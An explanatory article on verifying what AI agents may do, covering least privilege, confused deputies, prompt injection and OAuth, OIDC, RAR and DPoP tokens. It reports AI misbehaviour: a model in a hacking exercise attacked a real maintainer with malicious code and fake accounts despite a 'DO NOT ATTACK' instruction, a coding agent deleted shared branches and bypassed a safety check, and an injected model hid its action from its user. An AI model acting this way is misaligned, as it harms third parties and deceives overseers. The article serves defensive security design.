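# Verifying what AI agents are authorised to do across multiple parties

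## Agents, permissions and the parties involved

Authorisation for AI agents is the part of computer security that deals with which actions an agent may take, on whose behalf and within what limits. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in other systems, step by step, towards a goal. Agents read files, send messages, buy things and pass work to other agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) that agents do this under access controls designed for people and conventional services.

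Official guidance is still at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues that consists largely of questions to industry. In November 2026, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still listed it as soliciting comments. The project's first phase covers agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

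### Ana's task and its parties

Suppose Ana asks an assistant agent run by her employer to draft a report from two approved folders, buy a review of the draft from another company's agent for at most 200 euros in total, and send the result to one named client.

The assistant does all of this through tool calls. A tool is ordinary software, such as a file store or a payment service, with a description that the model can read. The model writes a structured request, and the program around the model executes it and returns the result, which may affect the model's next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or otherwise act on information. This includes requests that only read information, which often look harmless. Many tools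 now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for finding and calling them. One study the paper cites found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

A principal is a person, organisation, agent or service whose authority or responsibility matters to a decision. The word is an old one. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, used it for the entity that receives authorisations, and so for the unit of accountability. Surapani and colleagues stretch it to cover anyone whose authority, identity, obligations or accountability bear on a tool call, and sort principals into five layers:

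- Layer 0, the person. Ana starts the work, and her authority is the source of everything further down. People whose data the work touches belong here too, for example a customer whose details sit in one of the folders.
- Layer 1, the operator. Ana's employer chooses the model and the tools, sets policy and supplies credentials.
- Layer 2, the orchestrating agent. The assistant breaks the task into steps and picks a tool for each.
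- Layer 3, sub-agents. These take on part of the work, as the reviewing agent does here.
- Layer 4, tool endpoints. The file store, the payment service and the mail service carry out the calls.

The layers describe authority, regardless of how the machines connect. Ana might ask for something that her employer's policy forbids, and her employer might connect the assistant to tools that Ana has no right to use. The reviewing agent fits the scheme a little awkwardly. Surapani and colleagues picture sub-agents as workers that the orchestrator starts, but this one has its own operator and policies. They do allow for delegation between peers, and for chains that branch and merge.

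A folder in layer 4 needs protection, but the text in it may also contain instructions that Ana never gave. An agent that follows them becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

### Identity, credentials and signatures

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines whether the request is permitted. Either can fail while the other works. If the assistant identifies itself correctly and asks for a third folder, and the file store provides it just because it recognises the assistant, authentication has worked but authorisation has failed. If a stranger finds the assistant's payment key in a log file and uses it to order a review for 150 euros, the purchase is within the key's limits, but authentication has failed because the wrong party is making it.

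A credential is what an agent presents to exercise its permissions, such as a password, a key or a certificate. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, showing that a server has granted access. Many tokens follow OAuth, the authorisation standard that MCP relies on. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished two ways of organising permissions that help explain what can go wrong with credentials. A system can keep a list, for each object, of the principals who may use it, in which case it has to identify whoever is asking. Or it can issue tickets and treat possession of a ticket as proof of permission.

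API keys, which are fixed secret strings that programs send with their requests, and bearer tokens generally work for whoever holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that neither proves identity and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many users even give an agent their own password. The service may then be unable to tell the agent from the user, so nobody can say afterwards which of them acted. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it.

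A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from data with a private key, and that others can check with the matching public key. It lets them detect unauthorised changes to the data and verify who signed it. The recipient can also show it to a third party as evidence that the signer signed, which Chen, Moody and colleagues call non-repudiation in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*. NIST's glossary entry *digital signature* says these properties hold only "when properly implemented". Anyone who steals the private key can also sign as its owner.

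Issuers commonly sign tokens so that a file store can check whether anyone has altered the limits written into them. But a signature does not show whether the signer had the right to take the action requested in the message. If the reviewing company receives an order for 5,000 euros with a valid signature from Ana's assistant, it knows that the order came from the assistant, but not whether Ana let the assistant spend that much.

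### Tools, permissions, grants and approvals

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, name the different things that "the agent can send email" may mean. Tool availability is the ability to make the call, which the assistant has because it has a mail tool. A permission is a unit of policy that allows a specific operation. For example, the company's mail system may permit the assistant to write to any address. A task grant gives the assistant part of Ana's authority under stated conditions and within her employer's policy. Her grant covers one report and one client. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from Ana or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation or widens the grant, as when Ana reads the finished message and agrees that it can be sent.

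Usage varies, but Parkinson and colleagues define a grant as any policy decision that confers one or more permissions, whether or not the decision was made for a task. They also define effective authority as everything an agent can bring about at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach.

An agent's effective authority often far exceeds what its task requires. In one example, a coding assistant connects to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with an older type of token. With that token, the assistant can use roughly 40 tools on any repository open to the user, and 16 of those tools can make changes. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. An attacker may be able to exploit the excess access. A malicious instruction in a public repository reportedly caused an agent with this kind of access to read its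 user's private repositories and publish their contents.

A grant can also exceed the permissions it depends on. If Ana's employer has barred the assistant from one of the two folders, her request does not give the assistant access to it. Her approval of one message also does not cover a second message an hour later.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two design principles from the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, recur in nearly all work on agent permissions. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents and errors, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

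Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it depends on a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

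They paired these with a default of refusing access unless something permits it. A mistake in a rule that allows access tends to shut out someone entitled to it, who soon complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let in someone who isn't entitled to it, and may go unnoticed.

In one of their examples, an airline's reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for the flights in his charge. The airline can set these permissions in advance because it knows what each job involves. Organisations seldom match permissions to needs this closely, even for ordinary software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged.

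### When the program picks its own steps

A conventional program follows paths its developers wrote, so an administrator can work out beforehand what permissions it will need. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, based on text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

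A more fundamental problem than prediction is that the job no longer determines which privileges the agent needs. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for a report much like Ana's. In one, the agent works through the approved records on its own machine. In the other, it collects a wider set of data and sends it to an outside company's analysis service. Suppose both produce an equally good report. If the second plan needs every permission it requests, an administrator who limits permissions to what that plan needs will remove none of them, and will still have allowed far more than the report required.

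Zhou and Zhang therefore consider permissions when the agent chooses a plan. Let P be the set of plans that reach the goal well enough, A(p) the permissions that a plan p requires, and G the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for a plan p in P such that A(p) ⊆ G, meaning that the grant covers everything the plan needs. If it finds none, it can propose a wider grant, offer a reduced result or ask for clarification. The formula does not rank the plans that meet this condition. One plan may need sensitive local files while another may disclose less sensitive data to an outside company, and the choice between them depends on the policy.

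Current models do not reliably choose less privileged tools without being prompted. In one set of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have been enough.

One response is to match permissions to the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) restates least privilege for agents as the minimum permissions for the current task and context, adjusted as the task evolves, with explicit authorisation for anything more. Surapani and colleagues break the principle into levels, which apply readily to Ana's case. Her employer can limit which tools the assistant sees, check whether the current step needs the tool it has chosen, and restrict which folder, payee or amount the call may name. It can also limit how much of a file is returned to the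 model and how much authority passes to the reviewing agent.

Indirect power is harder to limit. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve access for another principal, and notes that an agent's reach also depends on which other agents it can influence. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem, in which finding out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read file X also requires checking whether he can change the rules for file X, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. Agents may also influence each other through ordinary messages, which no list of permissions records.

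Complete mediation also becomes harder, because a single action by an agent can set off effects in several tools, other agents and outside services. Surapani and colleagues argue that a model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, and that something outside the model has to decide whether to allow it. This is typically a policy engine, which is software that applies written rules to a description of the request. They accept that training can make models propose fewer unauthorised actions. But a trained model complies only with some probability, which is a weaker safeguard than a check that runs every time.

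### Where Ana's task needs permission

Ana gave one instruction, and it crosses at least four boundaries.

| Point | What Ana's grant allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reading the two approved folders | Other folders; changing or deleting files |
| Sharing the draft | Showing the draft to the reviewing agent | Showing it to anyone else |
| Paying | Up to 200 euros in total for the review | Other purchases; any payment that takes the total above 200 euros |
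| Sending outside | Sending the finished report to the named client | Other recipients; other documents |

Permission at one of these points does not carry over to the next. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a tax adviser, who may see a client's income figures but should not pass them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Similarly, the assistant's right to read a folder does not give it the right to send the contents to another company. Ana's request for a review implies that the reviewer may see the draft, but it is less clear what should happen if the reviewing agent asks for the source figures to check a table. Ana did not say, and her request states a goal rather than limits that a machine could check.

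The assistant may also disclose the folders' contents in a way Ana never considered. If it uses a hosted service to analyse them, that service receives the contents before any reviewer is involved. This disclosure needs its own permission.

Ana's 200-euro limit applies to total spending, so whoever enforces it has to keep a running total. A payment service that checks each order separately would accept two orders of 120 euros, even though together they exceed the limit.

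The last step can go wrong even when every component works as designed. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that correctly records the approved summary and its one permitted recipient. The system then issues a credential for the job that grants a general permission to send mail, without those limits. The mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the message to whatever address the agent supplied.

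## Checking permission instead of inferring intent

When Ana's assistant asks the file store for a document, the store could try to work out what the assistant is aiming at, or it could look up whether Ana's grant covers the document. The case for looking it up runs as follows:

1. Nobody can reliably read an agent's aims from its words or its behaviour.
2. Text from outside can change what an agent tries to do.
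3. A permission is a recorded fact that a third party can check.
4. Systems should therefore decide on the permission.

There is good evidence that an AI agent's aims are hard to infer and that outside text can change them. It is more doubtful that this justifies checking permission instead, because a recorded permission can differ from what the person wanted.

### Aims, words and behaviour

Some of the best evidence comes from an accident during a hacking exercise in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions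 outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm followed.

In its written reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how far that mistake explained the attack. They took the transcript from just before the model submitted the code and summarised it, as agents routinely do in long tasks. They inserted up to 16 statements into the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, then let the model continue from there with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and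 the limits of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its conduct did not change, and it continued the attack in every run even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared frequently continued an attack that they said, when asked, would harm real people.

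The size of this gap depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, all from Anthropic. The study also covers only hacking exercises, and Mythos 5 may be an unusually bad case. Anthropic assessed similar incidents in its own tests and found that Mythos 5 seemed to be an outlier for biased reasoning, which had declined across its production models over time.

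Behaviour is no easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-5.5's result is weak evidence of good aims, because its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles to an attack. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mostly about scope or harm, but it was also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect it was in an alignment test. The researchers could not tell whether the newer Anthropic models had become better aligned or just better at recognising tests.

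A monitor might instead read the model's reasoning as it works. In the replayed incident, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding tool in the project, though many human developers keep such files. Every invalid reason the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. Anthropic judged that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made the action look acceptable.

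An agent's statements and conduct are therefore some evidence of its aims, but too weak to justify a payment service releasing money. The written ban failed in those three runs because it was only more text for the model to read. Järviniemi and colleagues call for test environments that stop models from acting outside the exercise even if they try. That protection does not require anyone to know the model's aims.

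### Instructions hidden in outside text

An agent's aims can also change partway through a task. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into a document, web page or message that the agent will read. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) attributes the weakness to the way models take in the operator's rules, the user's request and retrieved content as a single stream, with nothing in the architecture to separate instructions from information. A line in a file in one of Ana's approved folders could therefore lead the assistant to send figures to a stranger while still finishing the report.

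Such attacks often fail. Shaw planted instructions in 43 test scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, carried out the attacker's goal in one. In that scenario, it told the user only that the ordinary task was done. Llama 3.1, a much smaller open model, never carried out the attacker's goal, although it reached the planted text in 41 scenarios. An earlier test reported a 62.8% failure rate for Llama 3.1, largely because faulty software did not deliver most of the attacks and counted legitimate tool calls as successful attacks. Shaw used fixed texts, though, and a determined attacker can adapt.

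An agent that obeys planted text is an example of the confused deputy problem. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), gave the problem its name with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. The trouble developed in four steps:

1. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
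2. Tymshare wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so it gave the compiler a licence to write files in that directory.
3. The billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of that file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system found that the compiler had its licence and allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

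The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company's licence, and it could not indicate which one a request relied on. Checking file names inside the compiler would not have solved this, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

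Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would have one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not make the compiler write to it.

Checking a permission is not enough if it is the wrong party's permission. In the story, the operating system checked the compiler's permission, even though the user had chosen the file. A mail service makes the same mistake if it checks only the assistant's general right to send mail. Zhou and Zhang add a rule that text an agent finds while working may inform a decision but cannot authorise anything. For example, the agent may take the client's current address from a company directory, but it may not add a second recipient just because a document in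 the folder tells it to.

### What a third party can check

The file store can compare the requested folder with the two that Ana approved. This check does not depend on why the assistant requested the file, and an auditor who repeats it next month will get the same answer. But it works only if the record of Ana's approval leaves little to interpret. A folder's name or a sum in euros is easy to compare with a request. "The finished report" is harder, because the mail service cannot distinguish a finished report from a draft unless someone has recorded which version Ana approved.

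*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares permission checks with guardrails meant to control the model's own behaviour. A protective instruction in the prompt cut the success rate of single disguised attacks from 63% to 29%, but an attacker allowed up to 25 attempts always succeeded. A defence built on task-bound permissions limited the same attacker to an 8% success rate, and the agent still completed 98% of ordinary tasks. When the attacker controlled the model completely, 23% of attacks succeeded, but none led to a severe action.

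These results come partly from a simulation that assumes guardrails weaken with repeated attempts. A simple list of allowed tools let the persistent attacker through 85% of the time, far more often than task-bound permissions did. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from how closely the permissions fit the task.

### Permitted but unwanted

Many of the actions an agent is permitted to take are ones its user wouldn't want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples based on incidents with the company's coding agent. When a user asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository), the agent issued a command to delete several from the shared server. When another user said "cancel my job", it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. When a deployment failed a safety check, it tried again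 with an option that skips the check. No attacker was involved, and the users' own accounts presumably allowed all of these actions.

Ana could have the same problem. The assistant might spend 200 euros on a two-line review, or send the client a report that the reviewer has just called misleading, and both actions would be within her grant.

People also often make grants too broad for convenience, and even a perfect check on a broad grant lets nearly everything through. Many users of Anthropic's agent had set standing rules that allowed it to run any command, and Anthropic had to suspend those rules so that the most dangerous commands would reach its automatic check. Asking people to approve each action may not help much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. Most of those requests are probably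 safe, but at that rate a recorded approval is weak evidence that the user thought about the request.

Before permissions can be checked, someone also has to turn Ana's one-sentence instruction into folders, a payee, a limit and an address. That means working out what she intended, although checking permissions was meant to avoid judgements about intent. Some systems derive rules from the request automatically, and others attach a declared purpose to it, but both still depend on someone or something interpreting her words correctly. It also isn't always possible to settle the details in advance, because the agent chooses its steps as it runs.

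This weakens the argument but does not defeat it. If a system interprets Ana's request before the assistant opens any files, text planted in the folders cannot affect the resulting permission. Ana can read the permission and correct it, and the assistant's later reasoning does not change it. The system may still misinterpret her request, but she is not trying to deceive it.

### Checking whether an action serves the task

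Another approach compares each action with what the user asked for. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, ask whether an action serves the user's task, instead of whether it is harmful. Their system uses a language model to extract the instructions in every message, including the agent's own plans and tool calls and any instructions in retrieved text. It then scores each instruction against each of the user's tasks. If e is an instruction and t₁, …, tₙ are the user's tasks, the model gives each pair a score c(e, tⱼ) between 0 and 1, and the total is

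C(e) = c(e, t₁) + … + c(e, tₙ).

The system treats e as misaligned if the total is 0. It blocks misaligned tool calls and reminds the agent of the user's goals. Useful preparation raises an action's score, so checking which meeting rooms are free scores highly when the user has asked to book one. Emailing Bob when the user named Alice counts as misaligned.

Jia and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. It cut the strongest attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 47.69% to 2.07%, and raised the share of user tasks completed under that attack from 50.08% to 69.79%. It did worst on the banking tasks, where 6.25% of attacks succeeded. The researchers used one benchmark and one family of models, now old, and ran each task once. They also warn that attackers may be able to craft text that gets past the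 checking model.

In Shaw's comparison, a second model that judged each call against the user's request did not stop the one successful attack, and the number of ordinary tasks missing a needed tool call rose from 4 to 6 out of 52. Limiting the agent to the tools the request called for did stop the attack. One successful attack is too few to rank the two methods, and the tool limit still relied on a classifier to interpret the user's request.

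Later systems try to find out what caused an action. MELON (Zhu et al., 2025) reruns the agent on the same retrieved content with a neutral prompt in place of the user's task. According to *APEX* (2026), MELON flags any call that appears in both runs, because the content alone was enough to produce it. *AttriGuard* (2026) suppresses the influence of instructions in the retrieved content and allows a call only if the agent still makes it. *PlanGuard* (2026) has a separate planner list the expected actions from the user's instruction alone. It then blocks tools not on the list and checks whether the details of the remaining calls fit the user's intent.

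Checks like these have trouble when the user leaves part of the decision to outside text. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks on a to-do list. The items on the list are then real instructions, so an attacker who can add an item can add an instruction. AttriGuard's evaluation excludes cases where the user explicitly delegates to untrusted content. These cases, together with attacks that affect only the agent's text, made up 62 of 944 attack cases.

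An action can also serve the task without being authorised. Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield as a test of relevance, which does not by itself authorise an action. For example, reading a third folder or paying for a 400-euro review might improve Ana's report even if neither is authorised.

Anthropic's automatic check for its coding agent comes closer to a permission check. It tests whether the user authorised the action, not just whether the action relates to the user's goal. The checking model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out retrieved content so that planted text cannot reach the model, and leaves out the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway it.

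The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not mentioned overwriting the repository's history. When Anthropic also withheld the user's messages, the checker missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. In August 2026, Anthropic made the check the default on several plans, reporting that it matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested.

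### Ana's task under both checks

If the file store, the payment service and the mail service check the assistant's permissions, and a separate model compares each action with Ana's request, the likely results vary by case.

| What the assistant does | Permission check | Task check |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a third folder that would fill a gap in the report | Refuses | Probably allows, because it helps the report |
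| Orders a second review for 120 euros after a first at the same price | Refuses, if the payment service keeps a running total | Probably allows, because a second opinion helps |
| Deletes old drafts from an approved folder, with a credential that allows changes | Allows | Should refuse |
| Emails the draft to a stranger, with a credential that allows any address | Allows | Should refuse |
| Adds a confidential figure to the client's report because of a line planted in a file | Allows | May allow |

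With a narrower credential, the permission check would also block the deletion and the email to a stranger. The task check would still be useful for actions that no one thought to exclude, though it would sometimes block legitimate work. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports results for a similar combination, in which guardrails were added to task-bound permissions. The guardrails reduced the success rate of single disguised attacks from 4% to 0.3%, but also reduced ordinary task completion by 4.5%. They made no difference when the attacker controlled the model.

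The confidential figure could get past both checks. The assistant is allowed to read the folder, the client is allowed to receive the report, and Ana asked for figures to be put into the report. To stop it, her employer would need a rule about which information may leave the company, or Ana would have to read the report before it goes out.

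## What OAuth and OpenID Connect tokens prove about an agent

The file store can check Ana's grant only if the grant arrives in a form the store can trust. Many online services use an OAuth access token for this. Anyone who has let an application read their calendar without giving it their password has probably used OAuth. The standard is nearly two decades old (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). OpenID Connect, a later standard built on OAuth, adds information about who logged in.

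### The authorisation code flow

OAuth involves four parties. Ana has the authority. The assistant, which OAuth calls the client, requests permission to use some of it. The authorisation server, which Ana's employer runs, decides on requests for access and issues tokens. The file store is a resource server, which holds the data and checks the token before acting.

When a user delegates authority to an agent, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend OAuth's authorisation code flow. For Ana's assistant, it would run as follows:

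1. The program around the model opens Ana's browser at the authorisation server. The request contains the assistant's identifier, the scope it wants (here, reading files) and a hash of a random secret that the program has just generated.
2. Ana logs in to the authorisation server, ideally with a passkey or another method that resists phishing. The assistant never sees her password.
3. The server shows Ana which application is asking and what it wants to do, and she consents.
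4. The server sends her browser back to the assistant with a short-lived code that works once.
5. The program sends the code directly to the authorisation server, along with the random secret, and authenticates itself as the assistant. The server returns an access token.
6. The program attaches the token to its request for a document.
7. The file store checks the token and decides whether it covers the request.

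Exchanging a code for the token keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might pick it up. A thief who copies the code still needs the secret from step 1, v, to get a token. The program sent a hash of that secret, c, at the start, and the server issues a token only if SHA-256(v) = c. Nobody can feasibly work out v from c. OAuth calls this protection Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE).

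Ana logs in and consents once, but the assistant may keep making requests for hours. If the server also issues a refresh token, the assistant can exchange it for new access tokens after Ana has left her desk. According to Flanagan, the group that maintains OAuth held a series of meetings in September 2026 on whether OAuth's older assumptions still apply when software acts with less direct human involvement.

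An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf by authenticating itself with no user present. Such a token doesn't reflect any decision by Ana, so a service that receives one has no reason to treat the request as hers.

### What the claims let the file store verify

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which consist of claims and the issuer's digital signature. A claim is a named statement, such as who issued the token or for whom the agent acts. The assistant's token for the file store might contain the claims below, with short names where real tokens often use web addresses.

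```json
{
  "iss": "employer-login",
  "client_id": "report-assistant",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
  "aud": "file-store",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The file store first verifies the signature with the authorisation server's public key, since otherwise anyone could forge a token. It can then use each claim in the token for a different check.

| Claim | What the file store can verify |
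|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The token comes from an authorisation server that the store trusts |
| client_id | The server issued the token to the assistant and not to some other application |
| sub (subject) | The assistant is acting for Ana |
| aud (audience) | The token is for the file store, so a token for the payment service fails here |
| scope | The permission covers reading files, so a request to delete one fails |
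| exp (expiry) | The token is still valid; this one expires at noon UTC on 5 December 2026 |

Kasselman and colleagues require resource servers to use both the agent's identifier and the user's when deciding on access. The file store can then record that the assistant opened a document on Ana's behalf. If the assistant had logged in with her password, the file store could not have recorded this.

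Two of the claims are less precise than they look. The client_id usually identifies an application, so if everyone in Ana's company uses the same assistant, all their tokens may contain the same client_id. The store then cannot tell one running copy from another. "files:read" covers more than the two folders Ana approved, so the store has to get that limit from somewhere else, such as its own access list or a more detailed token.

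Some access tokens are random strings that the resource server cannot interpret. The server uses a procedure called introspection, sending the token to the authorisation server to check whether it is active and what it allows. This requires an extra message between the two servers, but a stolen token of this kind reveals nothing about Ana by itself. Kasselman and colleagues therefore prefer it where a readable token would expose too much.

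### ID tokens and access tokens

If the assistant's program includes "openid" in the scopes it requests, the authorisation server returns a second token, the ID token. OpenID Connect defines it as a signed statement about a login. It identifies Ana and the server that authenticated her, and may give the time she logged in. Its audience is the assistant, which can use it to greet Ana by name or open her settings. The ID token does not authorise the assistant to read a folder or spend money.

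A service that accepts an ID token in place of an access token, or the reverse, can let an application misuse a token it holds legitimately. If the file store treated an ID token as permission, any application Ana signs in to could pass the store its ID token about her and read her files. A calendar application with a valid access token for Ana could likewise enter another service as her if that service accepted the token as proof that she had just logged in. Checking the audience prevents both, because neither token was meant for the service that receives it.

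An ID token also does not prove that a person was present. If Ana has given the assistant her password, the assistant can log in as her, and the server will issue the same ID token as if she had typed it herself. NIST considers this harder to fix for consumers than for companies, because a shop or bank has little control over the agents its customers use. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at separate login credentials for agents, tied to their users' identities, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

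### Why a scope cannot carry Ana's spending limit

A scope is a short string whose meaning the service fixes in advance. "payments:write" might allow a client to make payments, but it doesn't specify to whom or how much. The payment service could define a scope such as "pay-reviewer-200-eur", but it would need a different string for every payee and amount. Software that wasn't built to recognise the string would have no standard way to interpret it or explain it to Ana.

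If the limit is split into several scopes, the token does not show which limit applies to which payee. Suppose Ana also lets the assistant pay a translator up to 50 euros, and the token has the scopes "pay-reviewer", "pay-translator", "limit-200" and "limit-50". The assistant could pay the translator 200 euros and still be within one of the listed limits.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell address this in RFC 9396, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (2023), usually called RAR. RFCs are the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes its standards. RAR lets a client send a structured description of the permission it wants, in a parameter called authorization_details. Ana's limit could look like this:

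```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "review_purchase",
    "locations": ["payment-service"],
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "payee": "reviewing-company",
    "total_limit": {
      "currency": "EUR",
      "amount": "200.00"
    }
  }]
}
```

Every entry needs a type, which determines what other fields may appear. RAR defines a few common fields, including "locations" and "actions", and leaves the rest to whoever designs the service. In this example, the payment service would have to define "payee" and "total_limit". The authorisation server must reject unknown types and entries that break the rules for their type. It can show Ana the payee and the amount before she consents, and it returns the granted details with the token. A second entry could cover the translator, with the 50-euro limit attached to the right payee.

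NIST traces Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) to concerns about static, coarse-grained scopes. Even with RAR, the payment service has to keep a running total of what the assistant spends. If the first token expires and the assistant obtains a second with the same details, the service must recognise that both belong to one grant, or the assistant could spend 400 euros instead of the 200 Ana authorised.

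### Bearer tokens and tokens bound to a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a thief can use until they expire. A key-bound token works only for a client that can also prove it holds a particular private key. One way to do this is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the IETF standardised in 2023 as RFC 9449. It adds a few steps to Ana's flow:

1. The assistant's program creates a pair of keys. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and signs the request with the private one.
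2. The authorisation server puts a hash of the public key into the access token.
3. For each call, the program signs a small proof containing the type and address of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The file store checks the signature, compares the key with the hash in the token, and rejects a proof that is too old or that it has seen before.

A thief who has only the token now fails at step 4. NIST expects DPoP to mitigate many kinds of token theft, for both agents and people. Another method ties the token to the certificate that the program uses for its encrypted connection. This works less well when a proxy ends the connection and opens a new one, because the service behind the proxy no longer receives the original certificate.

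A DPoP proof does not cover the body of the request. If Ana's payment order passes through a compromised proxy, the proxy could change the amount without invalidating the proof. Kasselman and colleagues describe another method, based on HTTP Message Signatures, in which the agent also signs a digest of the body, so the payment service would detect the change.

None of this protects against an attacker who controls the program that holds the key, or against prompt injection. An attacker who persuades the model to order a second review does not need to steal anything, because the assistant's own program will sign the order.

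### Identifying the agent as a workload

In step 5 of the code flow, the assistant must authenticate itself. Applications often do this with a client secret, a fixed string with the same weaknesses as an API key. Kasselman and colleagues want agents to use something better. The July 2026 version of their draft, written by engineers at six companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The draft combines existing standards with others still in preparation and proposes no new protocol.

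AIMS treats an agent as a workload, meaning a piece of running software. Companies can already identify workloads with tools such as SPIFFE, a widely used standard for naming them and issuing their credentials. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, unique within its trust domain, a set of systems that accept the same authority for identities and permissions.

The identifier is of little use until the agent can prove that the identifier is its own. When Ana's assistant starts, a provisioning service gathers evidence about it, such as which software it is running and on which machine. If the evidence satisfies the company's policy, the service issues a short-lived credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The service replaces the credential automatically and can check the assistant again each time. The draft lets each company decide what evidence to require, but suggests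 using several independent signals where the risk is high.

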